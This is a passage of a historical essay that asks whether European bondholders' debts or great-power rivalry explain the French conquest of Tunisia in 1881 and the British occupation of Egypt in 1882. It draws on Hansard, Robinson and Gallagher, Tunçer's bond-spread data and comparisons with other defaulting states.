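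Modern writers on debt usually blame the French state more than speculators. Toussaint's title says that France used debt as a weapon to seize Tunisia. Fernández-Molina, in *Modelling for a Living*, describes the 1863 loan as the "original sin" of Tunisian national history and says that the debt gave France "the perfect excuse" for conquest. Calling the debt an excuse implies that France already had another reason to act. In 1881 France cited tribal raids on the Algerian border as its justification, not the debt, and Tunisia seems to have been paying its bondholders on time.

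The Spectator was certain that greed was to blame, but it also thought the quarrel with Italy was partly responsible. It reported that unread court papers would show how Roustan's conduct had brought France and Italy to the verge of war in 1879.

### Debt as a condition of conquest

The evidence supports only one of the three claims, that debt created the conditions in which conquest became likely. The support is for Egypt, where each step from the debt to the crisis of 1882 is well documented.

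Foreign control made the creditors' demands visible to ordinary Egyptians. Schölch cites the memoirs of Rivers Wilson, Egypt's British finance minister, who insisted in late 1878 on collecting all of Upper Egypt's overdue taxes when the region had almost no money. More than 10,000 people died in the famine there. Lutsky describes peasants walking to Cairo in 1879 to complain to the Khedive. An opposition press had appeared in 1877, with articles attacking both Ismail and the foreigners. The ministers then cut spending, officers went unpaid, and a riot broke out in February 1879. Hansard records that three days later a member told the Commons the riot might be partly the result of British and French pressure on Egypt to pay the May 1878 coupon.

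Without the debt, there would have been no European controllers and no quarrel with them over the budget. Egyptian officers would still have resented the Circassians and might still have mutinied. But Britain and France would have had much less reason to treat a mutiny in Cairo as their concern, and they would have had no officials of their own in the Egyptian government telling them to do so.

This does not mean the debt made conquest certain. In 1879 the powers settled a very similar crisis with a telegram from the sultan, and in 1882 they tried to get him to send troops. The debt explains why they could not ignore Urabi, but not why Britain invaded and France stayed out, since investors in both countries had lent to Egypt.

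The claim is weaker for Tunisia. Debt ruined the treasury, helped cause the revolt of 1864, and gave three governments a say in the Bey's finances. It also left him with little to spend on troops who might have policed the Algerian border. But Ahmed Bey had disbanded the standing army before the country took its first foreign loan, and probably no army Tunisia could have afforded would have stopped 30,000 French soldiers.

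## The case that strategy and rivalry decided

The other European powers might have kept a French army out of Tunisia, which the Bey could not do himself. In 1868 Britain and Italy blocked France's plan for sole control of the Bey's finances. By 1881 Britain had stepped aside, and Italy would not fight France alone. Historians who explain the conquests by strategy point to such changes to argue that governments took territory to protect their positions against one another, and that debts mattered mainly as openings or excuses.

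### Tunisia and the bargain at Berlin

In June 1878 the sultan secretly agreed to let Britain occupy and administer Cyprus in return for a British promise to help defend his Asian provinces against Russia. The news came out during the Congress of Berlin, where the European powers were settling the Balkans after Russia's victory over the Ottomans. The French foreign minister, William Waddington, resented Britain's new base in the eastern Mediterranean. Lord Salisbury placated him by privately saying that Britain would not stand in France's way in Tunisia. When Waddington asked for this in writing, Salisbury confirmed the substance in cooler language and declined to speak for Italy.

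Bismarck, the German chancellor, also encouraged France. Germany had taken Alsace and part of Lorraine in 1871, and he preferred France to pursue its ambitions in Africa rather than on the Rhine. A Franco-Italian quarrel would also leave Italy looking for allies. In May 1882, a year after the Treaty of Bardo, Italy joined Germany and Austria in the Triple Alliance.

The Bey's bonds played little part in this bargain. Ten years after insisting on a share in Tunisia's financial control, Britain gave up most of its influence there to get France to accept the occupation of Cyprus, which suggests that creditors were not directing British policy in Tunis.

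France still waited nearly three years. Many French politicians suspected Bismarck of setting a trap, and few voters cared about Tunisia. Italian competition made delay look riskier. Sicily is about ninety miles from the Tunisian coast, and far more Italians than French people lived in Tunisia. Even in 1900, after almost twenty years of French rule, up to seven-eighths of the European settler population had Italian roots, according to a work cited in *Arguing about Intervention* (Thomas and Toye, 2015).

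In 1880 France and Italy competed for a short railway between Tunis and its port, La Goulette, which a British company was selling. The Italian shipping firm Rubattino outbid a French company, and the Italian government guaranteed it a return on the investment. That July the Bey's prime minister sent the French government an agreement for French lines radiating from Tunis, which Thomas and Toye cite from the French archives. Land was also in dispute. Khayr al-Din, by then living in Constantinople, sold his large estate of Enfida to a company from Marseille. A neighbour named Levy, a British subject, claimed a right under local law to buy it first, and the French suspected the Bey's ministers of helping him.

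These companies wanted profits, and their complaints gave French officials in Tunis plenty to report. But Rubattino could pay as much as it did only because the Italian state backed it. In this case at least, a government used investors to gain a position, roughly the reverse of what Rochefort alleged about France.

Algeria mattered more to France than any of these investments. France had been conquering and settling it since 1830, and a French company was extending the Algerian railways towards Tunis. An Italian protectorate in Tunisia would have put a rival power on Algeria's eastern border and on both sides of the strait between Sicily and Africa. Fear of this would explain why France answered some tribal raids with an expedition of more than 30,000 men. In public, French officials said they were restoring regional order and upholding better standards of government. Thomas and Toye find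 that the British government justified invading Egypt a year later in much the same language.

Rivalry therefore explains the conquest of Tunisia better than debt does. It explains why France moved after the contests of 1880 rather than after the default of 1867. It also explains why Britain was willing to let it happen. Debt had left the Bey too poor to build his own railways and more dependent on foreign consuls, but France would probably have wanted to keep Italy out of a solvent Tunisia as well.

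### Robinson and Gallagher's argument

The strategic account of the occupation of Egypt is most closely associated with *Africa and the Victorians* (1961), by Ronald Robinson and John Gallagher with Alice Denny, which the Victorian Web quotes at length. The book begins its explanation about forty years before the invasion, with the question of why Britain had not wanted Egypt.

Between 1838 and 1841 Lord Palmerston, the British foreign secretary, forced the sultan and the ruler of Egypt to give up their trade monopolies. He expected British merchants to expand trade, which would fill the Ottoman treasury and pay for stronger armies under British-trained officers. British advisers would encourage representative government and secure property rights. Local merchants and landowners who prospered from these changes would come to power and look to Britain for guidance. Britain would then have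 a friendly state across its routes to the East without the expense of governing it.

Robinson and Gallagher argue that both British parties still preferred influence without direct rule in the 1870s. The Indian revolt of 1857 had shown how dangerous it could be to rule a large foreign population. Disraeli and Salisbury, whom their opponents accused of a new imperialism, did not want to make Egypt a second India.

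Ismail at first looked like the partner Palmerston had hoped for. He welcomed foreign trade, dug canals and built railways, but he financed the building with loans. After he defaulted, Britain and France tried to restore his finances in ways that destroyed his authority. They took the family estates, ended the landlords' tax privileges, cut the army and deposed Ismail. This left his successor, Tewfik, collecting debts for foreigners, and his subjects saw him as a puppet of Christian powers. The groups that should have supported him now had reasons to oppose him.

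In Robinson and Gallagher's view, Egypt was on the verge of anarchy by 1881. The French government tended to think it had a duty to rescue investors. The British government did not, but successive ministries believed that whoever controlled Egypt could cut the main route to India. They had relied on influence to keep that route open, and once influence failed they had to choose between occupying the country and losing their hold on it.

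The account explains well why politicians who disliked expansion might still order an invasion. Hopkins, who looks for the causes in Britain rather than in Egypt, rejects it. Schölch complains that the book contains many factual errors about events inside Egypt. This objection is serious because the argument depends on Egypt having been close to collapse before Britain intervened. In early 1882 Egypt was still keeping to the debt settlement. The army dominated an unstable government, but "anarchy" describes Egypt much better after the July bombardment than before it.

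### From the Joint Note to the vote of credit

Three days after Urabi's officers brought down the ministry in September 1881, Gladstone wrote to Lord Granville, the foreign secretary. In the letter, which Yıldızeli quotes, he was pleased that France valued "steady union & co-operation in Egypt", and he called this the main matter concerning Egypt. On 4 November Granville sent a despatch meant to calm the situation. According to Hansard, an opposition speaker later complained that it had not mentioned British interests.

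Gambetta, who had become French prime minister in November, drafted the much more threatening Joint Note of January 1882. In it, Britain and France declared that keeping Tewfik on his throne was the only guarantee of order in Egypt. They promised to act together against any threat to the existing arrangements, including the Dual Control. Gambetta closely linked the note to the Egyptian Chamber's demand to vote on the budget. Granville accepted his draft on condition that it did not commit Britain to any particular action.

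Gambetta fell from power within three weeks. His successor, Charles de Freycinet, did not want to send troops, so Britain had made a joint threat that France no longer meant to carry out. Robinson and Gallagher think Gambetta drew Britain into a firmer policy than it would have chosen, but Hopkins disagrees. Granville's condition suggests that he was reluctant, but he signed, and the British controller in Cairo wanted the Chamber's claim defeated as much as Gambetta did.

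Over the next few months the British government tried to get somebody else to act. Gladstone preferred Ottoman troops, because Egypt belonged to the sultan, and he then hoped for a mandate from the European conference at Constantinople. Citing Robinson and Gallagher, Yıldızeli reports that Lord Hartington, the secretary for India, insisted on preparing for a British expedition while Gladstone and most of the cabinet hated to consider one.

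On 6 July an opposition member asked whether the government would request money for warlike operations. According to Hansard, Gladstone answered that no state of facts called for it. Yet on 3 July the Admiralty had authorised Admiral Seymour to destroy the batteries at Alexandria if the Egyptians kept strengthening them. Seymour bombarded the city on 11 July. By 20 July Gladstone had announced a vote of credit, a grant of money beyond the ordinary budget. When a member asked whether it was for the canal or for a general occupation of Egypt, Gladstone replied, according to Hansard, that it was usual to give notice only of the amount.

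He explained his plan on 24 July, in a speech that Hansard reports in full. The government wanted £2.3 million and would raise it by adding threepence in the pound to the income tax for the second half of the year. Of the money for the navy, most would go on ships to carry soldiers. The force consisted of:

17,500 cavalry, infantry and field artillery + 3,700 supporting troops + 3,100 in reserve = 24,300 men

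Gladstone gave several reasons for sending them. A military party had seized power from the lawful ruler and was governing by violence. Britain had helped to put Tewfik on the throne and owed him support. It had also taken on important functions of government in Egypt by international agreement, and could not honourably abandon them. He mentioned the canal too, but called its insecurity "a symptom only" of a disease in the interior of the country.

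He did not mention the bondholders. Sir Wilfrid Lawson, a Liberal who opposed the war, did so the next day. According to Hansard, he told the House that Britain was carrying fire and sword into Egypt for the sake of usurers. Sir Charles Dilke, under-secretary at the Foreign Office, replied that any British government would rather resign than fight such a war. But Lawson had some evidence. He later reminded the Commons, according to Hansard, that before the war Gladstone had defined the aim as maintaining all established rights in Egypt, including those of the sultan, the Khedive, the Egyptian people and the foreign bondholders.

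The credit was close to the £2.36 million that Egypt paid each year in interest on its unified debt, and British taxpayers would be spending it on an expedition that would partly benefit private investors, many of them French. Ministers therefore needed to offer Parliament a better reason than the debt. The spending does not prove that they had another motive, since governments often spend public money for private benefit.

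### Why France stayed out

Gladstone told the Commons on 24 July that France would help to protect the canal but would probably do nothing more. He considered that help assured, but five days later the French Chamber refused to fund it by 450 votes to 75, according to The Spectator, and Freycinet's government fell.

The majority seems to have combined deputies who wanted no expedition with others who saw little use in guarding the canal while Britain took the rest of Egypt. According to The Spectator, Georges Clemenceau, a leading radical, argued that the matter should be left to the European powers jointly. French politicians also had to consider Germany, because troops sent to Egypt would be unavailable on the Rhine, and France had only just put down the revolt in Tunisia.

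France's decision not to intervene is important evidence for the strategic case. French investors had large Egyptian holdings, a Frenchman had built the canal, and France had been the more forceful partner in January. But France had no possession comparable to India at the other end of the route, and it had a dangerous neighbour in Germany. From bond holdings alone, one would expect both Britain and France to intervene, or perhaps France first. Their different strategic positions are consistent with Britain intervening alone.

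### Was the canal in danger?

By mid-June critics of the government were saying that Urabi had the canal at his mercy. On 22 June, according to Hansard, one of them called him "absolutely master of the situation" there and complained that Gladstone was trying to treat the canal and Egypt as separate questions. The speaker was describing what Urabi could do, and cited no attack on shipping or interference with traffic.

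The reports grew more alarming in early July. The Socialist Party of Great Britain's *An Earlier Bombardment of Egypt* reprints a passage from an older history about rumours of 5,000 disaffected soldiers watching the canal, Bedouins along its banks and explosives stored at Ismailia. Ferdinand de Lesseps, who had built the canal, asked the Egyptian ministry to protect the traffic and got a vague answer. The most serious rumour was that Urabi meant to blow up the canal at the first sign of British hostility.

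That rumour concerned a response to a British attack, and Lesseps gave a similar warning. On 6 July Lawson asked Gladstone about Lesseps's view that an attack on Egypt would lead to the canal's destruction. According to Hansard, Gladstone replied that he understood Lesseps's view to be that the canal would be closed if anyone attacked. He said he respected this opinion but would not be guided by it alone. If ministers had cared only about keeping the canal open to ships that summer, they would have had good reason not to bombard Alexandria.

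The danger to the canal was more real after the bombardment. The Spectator repeated a report that Urabi was meddling with the canal, along with news that he had cut off Alexandria's water and flooded land to slow the British artillery. He still left the canal open, by most accounts because he trusted Lesseps's assurances that Britain would respect its neutrality. Traffic stopped briefly in August, when the British navy seized the canal so that Wolseley could land his army.

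The evidence therefore does not support the claim that Egyptian disorder had put the canal in immediate danger and Britain intervened to save it. A broader argument about the canal is still plausible, because British ships made up about four-fifths of its traffic and a government might reasonably fear a hostile regime beside it even if that regime had done nothing yet. Dilke came close to this argument on 25 July, when he told the Commons that under despotic rule Britain's enormous stake in Egypt would be at the mercy of one man.

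However, protecting the canal did not obviously require capturing Cairo. Freycinet had proposed to guard the canal itself, and on 26 July, according to Hansard, Gladstone said the measures planned there were limited to its security and free passage. Gladstone wanted a larger war because he thought only a new government in Cairo could restore order and keep Britain's engagements. Robinson and Gallagher call this strategic, which is reasonable if one believes the canal could never be safe beside an unfriendly Egypt. But that reasoning would justify overthrowing almost any Egyptian government Britain distrusted, and it does not explain why Britain came to distrust this one.

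Galbraith and al-Sayyid-Marsot (1978), in *The British Occupation of Egypt*, doubt that the canal was the real reason for the occupation. According to Yıldızeli, they call its security the explanation most palatable to the Liberal party and the public. A Liberal could defend a threatened waterway more comfortably than a financial settlement, but ministers may also have believed the argument about the canal.

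### Officials, party and prestige

London made its strategic decisions using information that came mostly from Colvin and Malet, whose reports exaggerated Urabi's isolation. Schölch gives an example from the spring of 1882, when the Egyptian government had imprisoned a group of Circassian officers. People in Cairo told England that the prisoners had been cruelly tortured. A British journalist later wrote that Urabi had directed the torturers every evening. Malet did not repeat that story, but on 18 May he forwarded a report from a consulate interpreter, who said an unnamed prisoner had confided that he had been tortured. Schölch asks why the alleged torture was not the main accusation against Urabi at his later trial. The question is fair, but the absence of that charge does not show that nobody mistreated the prisoners.

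If reports like this one persuaded ministers that Egypt was under a brutal dictatorship, the ministers were defending British interests against a danger that their own officials had exaggerated. This would complicate Robinson and Gallagher's argument without refuting it. Schölch's own explanation is not purely strategic or bureaucratic, since he criticises the historian Agatha Ramm for emphasising Malet and Admiral Seymour while neglecting Colvin and Britain's financial interests.

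Other historians think that party politics and prestige mattered more than any calculation about Egypt. After France invaded Tunisia, Dilke began to regard Egypt as compensation for Britain. In July 1881 he formed a group of like-minded colleagues to watch Egyptian affairs and press for a stronger policy than Gladstone's (Yıldızeli, citing Hopkins). This was two months before Urabi's second mutiny and a year before the bombardment. At least one influential minister was therefore thinking about rivalry with France before there was a crisis in Egypt.

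Gladstone's party could have stopped him, but most of it did not want to. John Bright, the best-known opponent of war in the cabinet, resigned over the bombardment and told the Commons that it violated international and moral law. Hansard records Lawson saying that the Liberal association in Birmingham, Bright's own constituency, praised his conscience and then approved the government's efforts in Egypt. Lawson also read out a letter from a Liberal member who did not think the government was mistaken but admitted that it might be. The member refused to withdraw his support because he had worked too hard to keep the Conservatives out of power. Such loyalty explains why the cabinet lost so little support over the war, though not why it chose to fight.

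Prestige became more important once the fleet had opened fire. With Urabi still in Cairo, a British withdrawal would have looked like defeat. Yıldızeli cites a report in The Times that most liberal newspapers thought English public opinion would not let the cabinet retreat. Gladstone defended the bombardment purely as protection for the ships, but it made the invasion much harder to avoid.

Galbraith and al-Sayyid-Marsot go further and argue that historians look too hard for rational motives. Politicians often act on bad information, miscalculate, and afterwards explain their actions as serving the national interest, sometimes deceiving themselves as well as others. In their view, Gladstone did not control his cabinet's decisions on Egypt. Sir Edward Malet, who had been at the centre of events, wrote near the end of his life that he had still not found an explanation for the government's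 policy.

Ministers seem to have improvised more than planned in the two weeks between Gladstone's statement of 6 July and his notice of a vote of credit. But improvisation alone might as easily have led to a compromise with Urabi, and at each stage they ruled out leaving him in power. Confusion therefore explains the steps they took towards war better than it explains why they consistently rejected him.

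### Cromer's defence

Cromer defended the occupation in *Modern Egypt* (1908). He had a stake in justifying it because he had governed the country after the invasion, but he is unusually frank about what Britain lost by occupying Egypt.

Cromer argues by elimination that only Britain could take control of Egypt. He describes a country on the main route to the East, full of European capital and of foreigners with legal privileges. In his view, Urabi and his supporters could not have run such a complicated state, so a foreign power had to. The sultan would act only on impossible terms, and Cromer thought his troops would have brought misgovernment. He also thought a joint occupation with France or Italy would have led to quarrels among the occupiers. He adds that the English had a special aptitude for ruling what he calls Oriental races.

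The first step is the weakest. Cromer says that the Egyptian treasury was bankrupt in 1882. But he had helped to design the settlement under which it was paying its creditors, and Dilke told the Commons that Egypt's finances had been transformed since the terrible years of 1876 and 1877. Dilke had an interest in praising the Control, but the record supports him on solvency. Cromer's other reason is that Egyptians had been a subject people for centuries and were too ignorant to govern themselves. He offers this prejudice, common among British officials, in place of evidence about what the Chamber or Urabi's ministry had done.

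The later part of his argument is more useful. He concedes that the occupation damaged relations with France and the Ottoman Empire, drew Britain into continental politics, and might weaken it in war. Other powers could also use their rights in Egypt to punish Britain in unrelated disputes. His one reason for accepting these drawbacks is that Britain could not allow any other power's troops to occupy the country. He thus clearly presents rivalry as a motive while admitting that Egypt was a strategic burden. This motive also fits Dilke's interest in compensation for Tunisia. But the argument applies only if some power was going to occupy Egypt anyway, and in July 1882 no other government was preparing to do so. When Wolseley sailed, the French Chamber had just refused to pay even for troops to guard the canal.

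### The arrangement that broke

Robinson and Gallagher's own account is the best reply to the claim that strategy decided the occupation of Egypt. In their account, Britain had to intervene because its system of influence in Egypt collapsed. By 1881 that system consisted largely of financial control. The grievances they list came from the measures Britain and France took to make Egypt pay its debts, and they write that the Anglo-French financial arrangements were provoking a national revolt.

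British ministers said something similar. In his speech of 24 July, Gladstone recalled his warning of March 1876, when Disraeli's government was considering a British commissioner for Egypt's revenues. He had predicted that responsibility for one part of the Egyptian government would lead to another, until Britain came to "occupy the entire ground". He now told the Commons that the decisions of 1879 had made this true, and that an unbreakable chain of steps had brought Britain to its present position.

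Sir Stafford Northcote, Chancellor of the Exchequer under Disraeli, rejected the blame. According to Hansard, he replied that Goschen and his colleagues had started the Dual Control without the government, and that the decree of 1879 had reduced the controllers' powers. Dilke answered the next day that the later Control was political. Egypt could not dismiss the controllers without their governments' consent, and Italy, Austria and Germany had all asked for a share. Northcote was right about the wording of the decree, but Dilke's argument was stronger, because once the British government backed its controller, an attack on his position became an attack on Britain.

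Both men were defending their parties, but they agreed that the crisis had grown out of the supervision of Egypt's finances. Strategy may therefore explain why British ministers decided to invade and French ministers did not, while debt explains why they faced a crisis at all. Debt explains much less in Tunisia, because France was responding mainly to Italy.

Gladstone's claim that an unbreakable chain led from the Control to the war is still too strong. His government inherited the Control, but it took office in 1880, two years before the war, and Northcote reasonably asked why it had not altered an arrangement it thought so dangerous. It could also have given way to the Chamber over the budget, but chose to threaten it, partly because Granville wanted to stay aligned with France.

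## Whether financial control led to conquest or stood in its way

Tunçer argues, in a chapter of the 2021 collection edited by Pénet and Flores Zendejas, that the financial commissions in Egypt and Tunisia became obstacles to colonisation by Britain and France rather than instruments of it. This is almost the opposite of the view that the commissions prepared the way for European rule, which might seem to follow if supervision of Egypt's finances helped to cause the crisis of 1882.

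Tunçer argues that although France had the most influence in Tunisia and Britain in Egypt, rival countries' delegates on the international commissions could hold up plans that favoured the leading power. He adds that the commissions had no good way of settling disputes between groups of creditors, so investors never fully trusted them, and in the end France and Britain replaced international control with their own.

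Tunçer's argument that a financial commission could obstruct a conqueror is much better supported for the years after the invasions, when the new rulers tried to govern, than for the years before. Britain and Italy did stop France from taking sole control of the Bey's finances in 1868. But their delegates in Tunis did nothing to delay the French army in 1881, and the Caisse did not delay Wolseley's invasion of Egypt.

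### What the bond prices show

Tunçer's evidence that investors distrusted the commissions comes from month-end bond prices between 1862 and 1882. He takes each bond's current yield (its yearly interest as a share of its market price) and subtracts the yield on a safe government bond. He uses British consols for Egypt and French *rentes* for Tunisia. The difference, called the bond spread, is a rough measure of how much lenders feared a loss.

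The Tunisian bonds created by the settlement of 1870 paid 25 francs a year and sold for about 130 francs:

25 / 130 = 19.2 per cent

If *rentes* yielded 5 per cent, the spread was about 14 percentage points. At a price of 250 francs, the yield would have been 10 per cent and the spread 5 points, although the bond paid the same interest. During a default the yield is notional, because it is calculated from interest that nobody is receiving.

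The yield on Tunisian bonds rose steeply when the Bey missed his payment in August 1867. It did not fall quickly after the settlement of March 1870, because the commission could not begin work under it for two years, but it came down gradually between 1872 and 1876. Egyptian yields also did not fall at once when Ismail accepted the Caisse. Both countries' spreads fell significantly around the time of the French expedition of 1881. Tunçer thinks investors expected the debt problem to be settled, and he concludes that the two countries' credit began to recover only under French and British rule.

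For Tunisia, this conclusion is hard to reconcile with his own account, since the yield had already fallen for four years while the commission was in charge. For Egypt, the charts can hardly support it, because they end in 1882 and cover at most a few months of the occupation. The Egyptian series also switches from the 7 per cent loan of 1862 to the preference stock of 1877, which escaped the 1880 cut in interest on the unified debt. Because the preference stock was the best-protected Egyptian bond, a fall in its yield is a poor guide to how other bondholders were doing.

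Over a longer period, *Supersanctions and Sovereign Debt Repayment* (Mitchener and Weidenmier, 2005) reports that Egypt's average spread was 5.6 points before foreign control, which it dates from 1881, and 1.6 points during it, up to 1913. Egypt's credit therefore recovered under British rule. But the Caisse, with commissioners from several rival powers, remained in place for most of that time, so investors evidently did not need international control to end before they would trust Egyptian bonds.

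Even a large fall in spreads in 1881 and 1882 would not show that creditors had wanted conquest, just as the rise in Tunisian bonds did not prove Rochefort's charge. Investors can gain from an invasion they did not ask for, and Egypt's lower interest bill was itself good news for them. Investors were also coming to see foreign bonds in general as safer. Mitchener and Weidenmier allow for this by comparing Egypt with Chile, which paid its debts throughout the period. Their figures imply that Chile's spread fell by 0.85 points between the same two periods, about a fifth as much as Egypt's.

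Bond prices could also jump without conquest. In 1904 President Theodore Roosevelt declared that the United States would ensure its southern neighbours paid their debts, a policy known as the Roosevelt Corollary. Mitchener and Weidenmier (2004), in *Empire, Public Goods, and the Roosevelt Corollary*, find that the average price of bonds from countries in the American sphere of influence rose by 74 per cent in the year after his declaration. The United States annexed none of these countries, but investors had become more confident that someone would make their governments pay.

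### The Caisse against the British, 1882 to 1904

After 1882 Britain had troops in Cairo and advisers in the ministries, but it had only one commissioner on the Caisse. According to Tunçer, the French government and French bondholders refused to let the Caisse lose any of its authority. France also kept its representatives in the separate administrations that ran the railways and the former Khedive's estates. France had not supported the mixed courts at first, but by the time they came up for renewal in 1881 it saw them as a check on British influence.

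By 1884 Egypt owed compensation for the damage at Alexandria and was facing a revolt in the Sudan. The treasury was running out of money while the Caisse spent surplus revenue on redeeming bonds, as the law of 1880 required. In September the Egyptian government, on British advice, told provincial officials to pay the pledged taxes into the treasury instead of the Caisse. The Caisse's commissioners sued and won. Britain then had to bargain with the other powers, and in March 1885 six governments agreed to guarantee a new loan of £9 million. Germany and Russia each gained a seat on the Caisse.

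The agreement of 1885 also restricted Egypt's spending. Once revenue had covered the debt and a fixed allowance for ordinary administration, the government could keep only half of the rest. To spend another £100,000 on schools or drains, it had to collect another £200,000. British officials in Cairo worked under this rule for nearly twenty years.

Another dispute began in 1896, when Britain decided to send the Egyptian army into the Sudan. The Caisse voted four to two, with France and Russia against, to grant £500,000 from its reserve fund. The opponents went to the mixed courts, which ruled the grant unlawful, and Egypt had to repay the money. The British Treasury lent £800,000 instead.

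Germany voted with Britain on that occasion, but it expected favours in return. In the mid-1880s Bismarck had used Britain's need for German votes on Egypt to get his way over colonies in Africa. Edward Grey, a junior Foreign Office minister in the early 1890s, recalled in his memoirs that Germany threatened to withdraw its support in Cairo unless Britain stopped competing with German firms for railway concessions in Turkey, and Britain gave way.

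France stopped obstructing the British only in April 1904, when the two governments settled their colonial disputes. France accepted the British position in Egypt, and Britain accepted that France would have the leading role in Morocco. A decree later that year left the Caisse with little to do except receive certain taxes and pay the interest. It also released several million pounds that the Caisse had held in reserve.

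These twenty-two years are the best evidence for Tunçer's argument, though they also show the limits of financial control as an obstacle. The Caisse cost Britain money, held back public works and gave Germany something to bargain with, but it did not make Britain leave. An Anglo-Egyptian army conquered the Sudan in 1898 despite the lost court case.

France abolished Tunisia's commission in only three years, largely by guaranteeing the entire debt. Britain guaranteed only the 1885 loan to Egypt, jointly with five other powers, which kept a financial as well as a political interest in the country.

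### Control without conquest

Tunçer lists nine governments that defaulted between 1868 and 1898: Tunisia, the Ottoman Empire, Egypt, Spain, Argentina, Portugal, Greece, Serbia and Brazil. Five had to accept foreign financial control. Of those five, Tunisia and Egypt lost their independence, while the Ottoman Empire, Greece and Serbia did not.

The Ottoman Empire is the most useful comparison, because its debt was at least as heavy relative to revenue. Stolz (2021), in *‘Impossible to provide an accurate estimate’*, describes a meeting of British bondholders in London in October 1875, just after the Ottoman government announced it would suspend part of its interest payments. A lawyer named Cornelius Surgey put the foreign debt at £214.5 million, almost ten times the yearly revenue of £21.7 million. Egypt's debt of £91 million in 1876 was between eight and nine times its revenue. Surgey argued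 that Britain should act when its subjects had lent so much, just as it would demand redress if someone murdered a British subject in China.

His total was less reliable than it sounded. Stolz finds that the bondholders' own experts, several of them prominent in London's Statistical Society, thought nobody could calculate the exact size of the debt or how much of it British subjects held. Every method of counting favoured some investors over others, but the campaign still succeeded. In November 1875 Lord Derby told the bondholders that, by "the invariable rule", private loans to foreign states did not merit government protection. Less than three years later, at the Congress of Berlin, the powers agreed for the first time to negotiate with the sultan's government on the bondholders' behalf.

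The negotiations led to the Ottoman Public Debt Administration, which the sultan created by decree in December 1881. It collected about a quarter of the state's revenue and passed it to the creditors' banks. Its council consisted mainly of representatives of European bondholders, with one member for the bankers of Istanbul, but most of its staff were Ottoman subjects. The powers arranged this financial control of the sultan's own government between the French invasion of Tunisia and the British invasion of Egypt, and none of them tried to occupy Istanbul.

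One reason may be that the sultan kept three-quarters of his revenue, while creditors took about half of Tunisia's and at least half of Egypt's. That left him more money to pay soldiers and officials, groups whose anger had brought down governments in Cairo. His ministers also found the arrangement useful. *Leveraging Foreign Control*, a study of the Ottoman default, argues that foreign control improved the empire's credit because the government was willing and able to cooperate with it, partly to contain powerful local interests. According to Stolz's summary, Tunçer's 2015 book comparing the Ottoman Empire, Egypt, Greece and Serbia had already described control as a tool of the Ottoman state.

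The historian Murat Birdal, cited by Stolz, found that foreign bondholders sometimes supported the Ottoman government against the treaty privileges of European merchants. They wanted the government to have enough revenue to pay them, even if merchants from their own countries had to pay more tax.

Tunçer thinks the mixture of nationalities on the Ottoman council helped it succeed, which is hard to reconcile with his view that the same mixture was to blame for the failures in Tunis and Cairo. The balance of power behind each commission probably explains the different outcomes. No country could expect to push all its rivals out of Istanbul, so each had a reason to make the council work. But France could hope to push its rivals out of Tunis, and Britain could hope to do the same in Cairo.

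Greece defaulted in 1893 but accepted foreign financial control only in 1898, after it had lost a war to the Ottomans and owed them an indemnity. Germany pressed hardest for this control. Greece could then borrow again, and it spent much of the money on its army. By Mitchener and Weidenmier's figures, it enlarged its territory by 68 per cent in the wars before 1914. So a government could conquer territory while foreigners supervised its revenues. Serbia, which accepted a looser form of control in 1895, also gained territory in the Balkan Wars.

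### Morocco and three American defaulters

Morocco fits Tunçer's conclusion much less well. In 1904, as Morocco was rescheduling its debts, a group of French banks lent the sultan 62.5 million francs with the French foreign ministry's encouragement. The loan was secured on 60 per cent of the customs revenue, and the French bondholders' agents supervised its collection in the ports. After Germany objected to French dominance, a conference at Algeciras in 1906 gave other countries shares in a new state bank, but France kept the leading position.

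In July 1907 tribesmen at Casablanca demanded the removal of the French customs controllers, and a crowd killed several European workers. French warships bombarded the town and troops occupied it. Morocco borrowed another £4 million in 1910. The next year rebels besieged the sultan in Fez, a French army marched to relieve him, and Germany sent a warship to Agadir in protest. In November 1911 Germany accepted French control of Morocco in exchange for land in central Africa. Morocco became a French protectorate in 1912, with a separate zone for Spain.

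In Morocco, then, financial control looks like an instrument of conquest. Foreign customs officials helped provoke the violence that brought in French troops, much as European officials had helped provoke the officers' movement in Egypt. But Morocco also supports the reasoning behind Tunçer's argument. A debt commission can obstruct a would-be conqueror only if its rivals have power over the commission, and in Morocco the bondholders' agents were French from the start.

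In Mexico, foreign troops came without any earlier financial commission. President Benito Juárez suspended payments in July 1861, and Britain, France and Spain sent forces to seize the customs at Veracruz. Britain and Spain withdrew in 1862 once it was clear that Napoleon III wanted more than the money. France made Maximilian emperor, then withdrew its army under pressure from the United States, whose civil war had ended in 1865. Mexican republicans shot Maximilian in 1867. Mitchener and Weidenmier's list shows Mexico in default again from that year until 1887, but nobody invaded. The main difference from 1861 was that the United States was now able to object.

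Peru defaulted in 1876 and also escaped control by foreign governments, although it lost territory to Chile in a war over nitrates. Under a contract of 1889, Peru's creditors cancelled the debt in return for the state railways for 66 years, two million tons of guano, five million acres of land and some steamboats. Mitchener and Weidenmier count six settlements in which private creditors took property like this, and three of the debtors defaulted again within ten years.

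Venezuela stopped paying its debts in 1898, during a civil war in which foreigners also lost property. In December 1902 Britain, Germany and Italy blockaded its ports, and German ships bombarded a fort. President Cipriano Castro agreed to arbitration in February 1903. The three powers took no territory, but a tribunal at The Hague then rewarded them for using force by ruling that Venezuela had to pay them before its other creditors.

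| Debtor | Default | Foreign financial control | Force by creditor states | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico | 1861 | None beforehand | Three-power landing, then French war | French-backed emperor fell in 1867 |
| Tunisia | 1867 | Three-power commission, 1869 | French invasion, 1881 | French protectorate |
| Ottoman Empire | 1875 | Bondholders' council, 1881 | None over the debt | Independent |
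| Egypt | 1876 | Caisse and Dual Control, 1876 | British invasion, 1882 | British occupation |
| Peru | 1876 | None; creditors took railways | None over the debt | Independent |
| Greece | 1893 | International commission, 1898 | None over the debt | Independent |
| Serbia | 1895 | Looser control, 1895 | None over the debt | Independent |
| Venezuela | 1898 | None beforehand | Three-power blockade, 1902–03 | Independent |
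| Morocco | 1903–04, rescheduled | French bondholders' agents, 1904 | French landings from 1907 | Protectorate, 1912 |

Conquest followed financial control in three of the six controlled states. France also tried to conquer Mexico, where no commission existed. Debt size does not explain the pattern, since the Ottoman Empire owed more relative to its revenue than Egypt did.

### Counting defaults and gunboats

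Mitchener and Weidenmier use a larger sample of 43 defaults by 25 countries during the gold standard period, 1870 to 1913. They define a "supersanction" as military pressure by foreign governments, or foreign control of a debtor's finances, in response to a default. Twelve of the defaults, or 28 per cent, led to supersanctions, and these twelve accounted for about 40 per cent of the defaulted debt. The supersanctions lasted a little over eleven years on average.

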